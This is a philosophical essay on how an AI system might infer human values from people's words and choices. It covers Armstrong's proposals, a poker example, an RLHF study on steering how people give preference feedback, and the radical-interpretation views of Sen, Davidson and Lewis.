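Armstrong's proposal to train a lie detector on facts and then apply it to values begins with a puzzle. People sometimes claim values they plainly lack, and their grimaces and hesitations reveal the lie. But why should lying about values produce any signs if nobody else can ever check what a person values?

*Using lying to detect human values* proposes that people have a model of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. On this account, people's values feel like facts to them, and lying about values triggers the same responses as lying about facts. If so, a detector trained on lies about the weather might also work on lies about liking cake.

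Researchers could test part of this by asking people what foods they like, telling half of them to claim the opposite in an interview, and checking whether a detector trained on factual lies could identify that half. Success would show that the detector can detect when people depart from their own view of what they like, but not that this view is correct. It would still miss someone who sincerely but wrongly claims to love animals.

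More precise questions might expose some of these mistakes. One commenter on the post calls the statement "I value animals" pretty worthless, and suggests that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. People may find it harder to maintain a flattering view of themselves when they have to name what they would give up, though they can misjudge that too.

Armstrong goes further in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, where he considers defining a person's reward function as the one they model themselves as having. In his example, a person offers more for an object when they see a higher, irrelevant number, but sometimes they foresee this and arrange not to see the number. Armstrong thinks this makes it reasonable to call the influence a bias, since the person opposes it in themselves. Likewise, a dieter who asks her friends to keep cake away gives better evidence than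 one who only says she dislikes eating it. An observer could still wonder whether she is being too strict when she plans ahead.

The animal lover takes no such precautions, but their friends may see them more accurately. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong also proposes assuming that people's models of each other's preferences and rationality are informative. Most people would agree, for example, that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone who shares an intimate secret probably trusts the listener. He thinks they agree because people use the same mental machinery to assess themselves and one another.

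That would explain why people agree, whether or not they are right. If the machinery makes everybody overlook the same selfish motive, the speaker, the friends and the people who label the training data will all miss it. So this support is much weaker against a mistake that most people make about themselves than against an individual who lies or has an unusual blind spot.

### Looking inside the decision

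The theorem about planners and rewards assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so it might help to look at how they reach their decisions.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice (not the Alice who orders cake) is playing poker against Bob. She has two kings, and the cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. The chance of this would be 1 in 990 if his two cards were random, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner, or fold and let Bob have it.

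She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks the cards favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. According to *Poker example*, her move constrains only the combination of her beliefs and preferences, not either one separately.

Now suppose we can read the procedure in her head. It estimates her chance of winning and compares it with 50%. In this hand, an estimate based on the cards is high and one based on Bob's manner is low.

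| How she estimates her chance of winning | Calls if it is above 50% | Calls if it is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From the cards | Calls | Folds |
| From Bob's manner | Folds | Calls |

She seems to want to win if she calls because she estimates from the cards that her chances are high enough, and to lose if she calls because she estimates from Bob's manner that they are low enough. We can tell these two kinds of player apart by the procedure that led to the call, but not by the call alone.

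However, this works only if the number in her head is an estimate of her chance of winning. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* examines this difficulty. Suppose one part of the procedure produces a number that changes with how confident Bob looks, which we might call her estimate of how she will do against him. But if she thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence means that his cards are poor, so the same number means the opposite and she seems to want the opposite too.

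Armstrong suggests looking at how the part behaves in other circumstances. If the number moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or rises when Alice's own cards are better, it is more plausibly an estimate of her chances. He also considers Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which card it refers to. The guesser uses an internal map of which words the teammate connects, but the map is wrong and gets worse with every round. We might still call it a model of the teammate if it belongs to a larger set of processes the guesser uses whenever they see or think about the teammate.

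These are sensible tests, but they assume that a part which tracks something in the world represents it. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a commenter objected that this leaves values as unidentifiable as before. Armstrong replied that the theorem covers only behaviour, so looking inside the agent adds information. He also proposed a definition in which people imagine situations and label some outcomes as better or worse than others, and their preferences are built from those labels.

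The commenter found this more promising but raised another difficulty. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains labels for your values as well as mine, and an observer has to know which are which. Somebody also has to decide whether reflexes count as values. Armstrong said he didn't think they did, although a person's attitude to their own reflexes might.

Looking inside a mind therefore replaces an assumption about speech with assumptions about what its parts represent. That may be progress, because these assumptions must fit thousands of details at once. But the commenter predicted in 2018 that most neuroscientists would say their models and data were not good enough to do this for people. Armstrong admitted that he was mostly thinking of the "science fiction superpowers" end of neuroscience.

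### Training people to fit the model

Researchers could try to make people's answers relate to their values in a known way, instead of finding out how they relate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compare short clips of behaviour. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), an AI system learns from such comparisons. The system has to assume a rule for how people choose the better clip, and it will learn the wrong values if they use a different rule.

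In the study's driving game, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes two moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes two moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Most it can still score afterwards | 43 | 47 |
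| Best possible total after this start | 43 | 45 |

Someone who judges by the points in the clip, which researchers call partial return, prefers A by two points. Someone who judges by regret, or how far the driving fell short of the best possible, prefers B by two points. With noisy rationality, each would pick their preferred clip about 88% of the time. If people judge by regret but the system assumes partial return, it will use their answers to overestimate the value of driving towards the goal or underestimate the value of coins.

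The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule:

- Showing them the figures for each clip, such as its points or its regret, brought their answers close to whichever rule the researchers chose. In practice nobody could do this, because calculating the figures requires the very values that the system is trying to learn.
- Training them in a rule also brought their answers close to it. But when people had to apply their training to a new kind of task, their answers did not conform to one of the rules at all, perhaps because the process was too tiring.
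- Changing only the wording of the question moved answers towards the chosen rule, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

This support makes the planner behind people's answers more predictable, so the observer has less to guess, but it can't establish that the values behind the answers are the person's own. As in the mushroom game, the researchers could check people's answers only because they had set the values themselves.

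Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That distinction is clear in a game with fixed points. Outside such a game, training someone to judge meals by their long-term effects might also make them care more about those effects, and their answers alone would not show whether their values had changed. The paper also cites evidence that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have. Those answers may be sincere as advice, but they are not reports of what the person prefers.

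### The case for listening to talk

Philosophers and economists debated how to use words and choices as evidence of what people value long before anyone tried to program a computer to do it. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen argued that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning people's preferences from introspection and conversation, and underestimated the difficulty of learning them from choices. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If both stay silent because they follow a moral code, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will get them wrong. Asking the prisoners might reveal that their choices differ from their preferences.

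LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for one agent to act reliably on another's values in complex cases. On this view, the main obstacle is missing information, and language can convey more complex information than anything else can. For instance, a customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, while the grocer wants to get rid of food that is about to expire.

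Both arguments give good reasons to listen to what people say. But a link between speech and values must still be assumed, because people can describe values they don't hold in as much detail as those they do. Sen's argument shows that choices have no special authority as evidence of a person's values, but not that words do.

### Three unknowns at once

In essays collected in Davidson (2004), *Problems of Rationality*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson treats the problem as having three unknowns: what a person wants, what they believe, and what their words mean. He begins with the first two. A climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may have the view, and a harder one certainly does. Suppose the easy climb is worth 1 to him with the view and 0 without it, and the hard climb is worth 0.5. If he thinks the easy mountain has the view with probability p, its expected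 value to him is p, so he will choose it only if p is above 0.5.

An observer who knows these values can therefore learn something about his beliefs from which mountain he climbs. An observer who knew that p was 0.3 and saw him choose the easy mountain would learn that the hard climb was worth less than 0.3 to him. An observer who knows neither his values nor his beliefs is in the same position as with the poker player.

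The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both desires and beliefs from choices alone. Suppose the climber has a preference between wine and beer, but doesn't care which of two bets he gets. One gives him wine if it rains and beer if it doesn't, and the other gives him the reverse. Then he must think rain is exactly as likely as not. An observer can use one such event to construct bets that measure how much the climber wants other things, and then how likely he thinks other events are.

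Ramsey's method assumes that people choose what they prefer. Only this assumption rules out the possibility that they have the opposite preferences and choose what they least want. The method also assumes that the observer knows what the person thinks the bets are, which usually requires understanding the person's language.

Davidson therefore adds meaning as the third unknown. He proposes that the interpreter start with which of two sentences a person would rather have true, before knowing what either means. The interpreter then looks for meanings, beliefs and desires that together make sense of the whole pattern of preferences. To do this, the interpreter must assume that the person is broadly consistent and shares much of the interpreter's view of the world.

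On Davidson's account, we must make this assumption to interpret anybody. He holds that people have beliefs and desires only as part of a roughly rational pattern, and that the less rational the pattern is, the less we can say about what they think. The mirror image would then not be a rival explanation, because if someone's behaviour never served their supposed desires, nothing would make those desires theirs.

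Davidson's interpreter only needs to tell, often enough, which sentences the speaker really holds true or wants to be true. Not every statement has to be true, or even sincere. Davidson warns that "too much weight should not be put on sincere, literal assertion", which he thinks is not very common. This requirement resembles the weak assumption that most reports are true, and like that assumption, it helps little with one doubtful remark.

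### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis (1974), also an American philosopher, imagines in *Radical Interpretation* that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in any circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, and proposes six principles that an answer should satisfy as well as possible. The last column applies them to the dieter.

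| Principle | What it requires | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place | Her wanting fruit at home and cake at parties for its own sake |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give good reasons for what he does | An anti-rational or indifferent planner |
| Truthfulness | He takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully, and expects others to | Treating her sentences as mere noises |
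| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules | "Fruit" meaning cake on Tuesdays |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive | Her constantly hiding her beliefs for no reason |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | Her wanting one thing in her words and another in ours |

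The principle of truthfulness does not guarantee that Karl describes his values correctly. Lewis's example is the word "Ionlay!", meaning that a lion is present. If Karl is truthful in his language, he wants to say it only when there is a lion, believes that others want the same, and expects a lion when he hears it. He could meet all these conditions and still be wrong about what makes him happy.

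Lewis's Manifestation principle comes closer, but it covers only beliefs. Lewis thought there should be a companion principle for desires, but writes that he did not quite see how to state it. The truthful-report assumption is an attempt at such a principle, and the trouble with aunts suggests why it is hard to state.

Lewis's preferred method also interprets speech at a different stage from the joint models. He would first use the principles of charity and rationalization to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour. He would then work out what Karl's sentences mean. The joint models start with sentences whose meanings are given and use them to infer the goal. Lewis can do without that evidence because he already assumes, by charity, roughly what people want. An observer who prefers not to assume that other people share the observer's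 values has to learn more from what people say.

The six principles can also conflict. If the dieter values fruit, eating cake at parties violates the principle of rationalization, and if she values whatever she eats, her desires are hard to reconcile with the principle of charity. Lewis accepts that different compromises between the principles may be equally good, and suggests "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible example. In such cases there may be no fact about which interpretation is right. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

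### Is the assumption true, or is it a definition?

Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function. No observation can favor one assumption over another, so in his view we can judge whether they define human values well, but they are not correct or incorrect in themselves. He thinks a definition based on a large collection of people's statements, and their statements about those statements, would be somewhat useful but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

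A realist replies that people have values whether or not anyone can infer them, and that the truthful-report assumption is true of some people and false of others. One commenter pointed out that Armstrong's post on regret seems to assume there are no such independent facts, although a realist could accept everything else in it. The objection is fair, because a question can have a factual answer that nobody can discover. Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of definition. The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour and leaves open whether people have values to infer.

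The realist still has to explain what makes it true that someone has one set of values rather than another. The commenter who doubted that values were identifiable had said that he might think a person had some values when they actually had others, and Armstrong asked him what "actually" meant. The commenter replied, roughly, that a person's real values are the ones he would attribute to them if he had a lot of time to reflect and better information. He called this only a pseudo-definition and added that he couldn't use it while he was still reflecting.

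A comment on Armstrong's self-modelling post describes a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether they value taking it or are merely addicted, although the experience stays the same. If we define their values as whatever they currently believe them to be, their values change each time and they are never wrong, whereas a realist can say that they were sometimes wrong. A defender of the definition could require longer reflection first, but the philosopher might never settle, or might settle on different answers depending on what they read. Armstrong replied that the matter is indeterminate in principle, although we can make some good judgements in practice.

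Another response is that needing an assumption is not a problem. To deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past, and we readily do. We could likewise build into a machine the assumption that people's reports are truthful.

The comparison with the sunrise is only partly reassuring, because we would notice if the sun failed to rise. But if we wrongly assumed that the dieter's private remarks were true, nothing she said or did would reveal the mistake, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. A closer comparison is the assumption that other people feel pain when they cry out. Observing behaviour can't prove that either, but hardly anyone thinks the assumption is unreasonable or calls it a mere definition.

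Lewis combines the two views. He thinks our ordinary principles about people are partly a definition of belief and desire, and partly an empirical claim that nearly every human being has a set of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits the principles. That claim could have been false. If people's words, choices and precautions had followed no orderly pattern, no assumption about truthful reports would have produced a sensible account of anyone.

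In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he adds that we should interpret people as members of a kind. In a mass-produced calculator, a certain internal state means that a particular number is in memory. The state still means this in a faulty calculator where it has unusual effects, because that is what it means in calculators of that model. Similarly, the dieter might be in the state that in most people is a desire for fruit, even if a desire for cake would better fit what she says and eats.

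So a rule that links speech to values could hold for people in general and still give the wrong answer about a particular person. However, Lewis holds that the interpretation that best fits the whole kind is automatically correct, which a realist would deny. If several interpretations fit equally well but differ about her values, he counts those values as indeterminate to that extent. One option he then allows is to attribute to her only what all the interpretations have in common.
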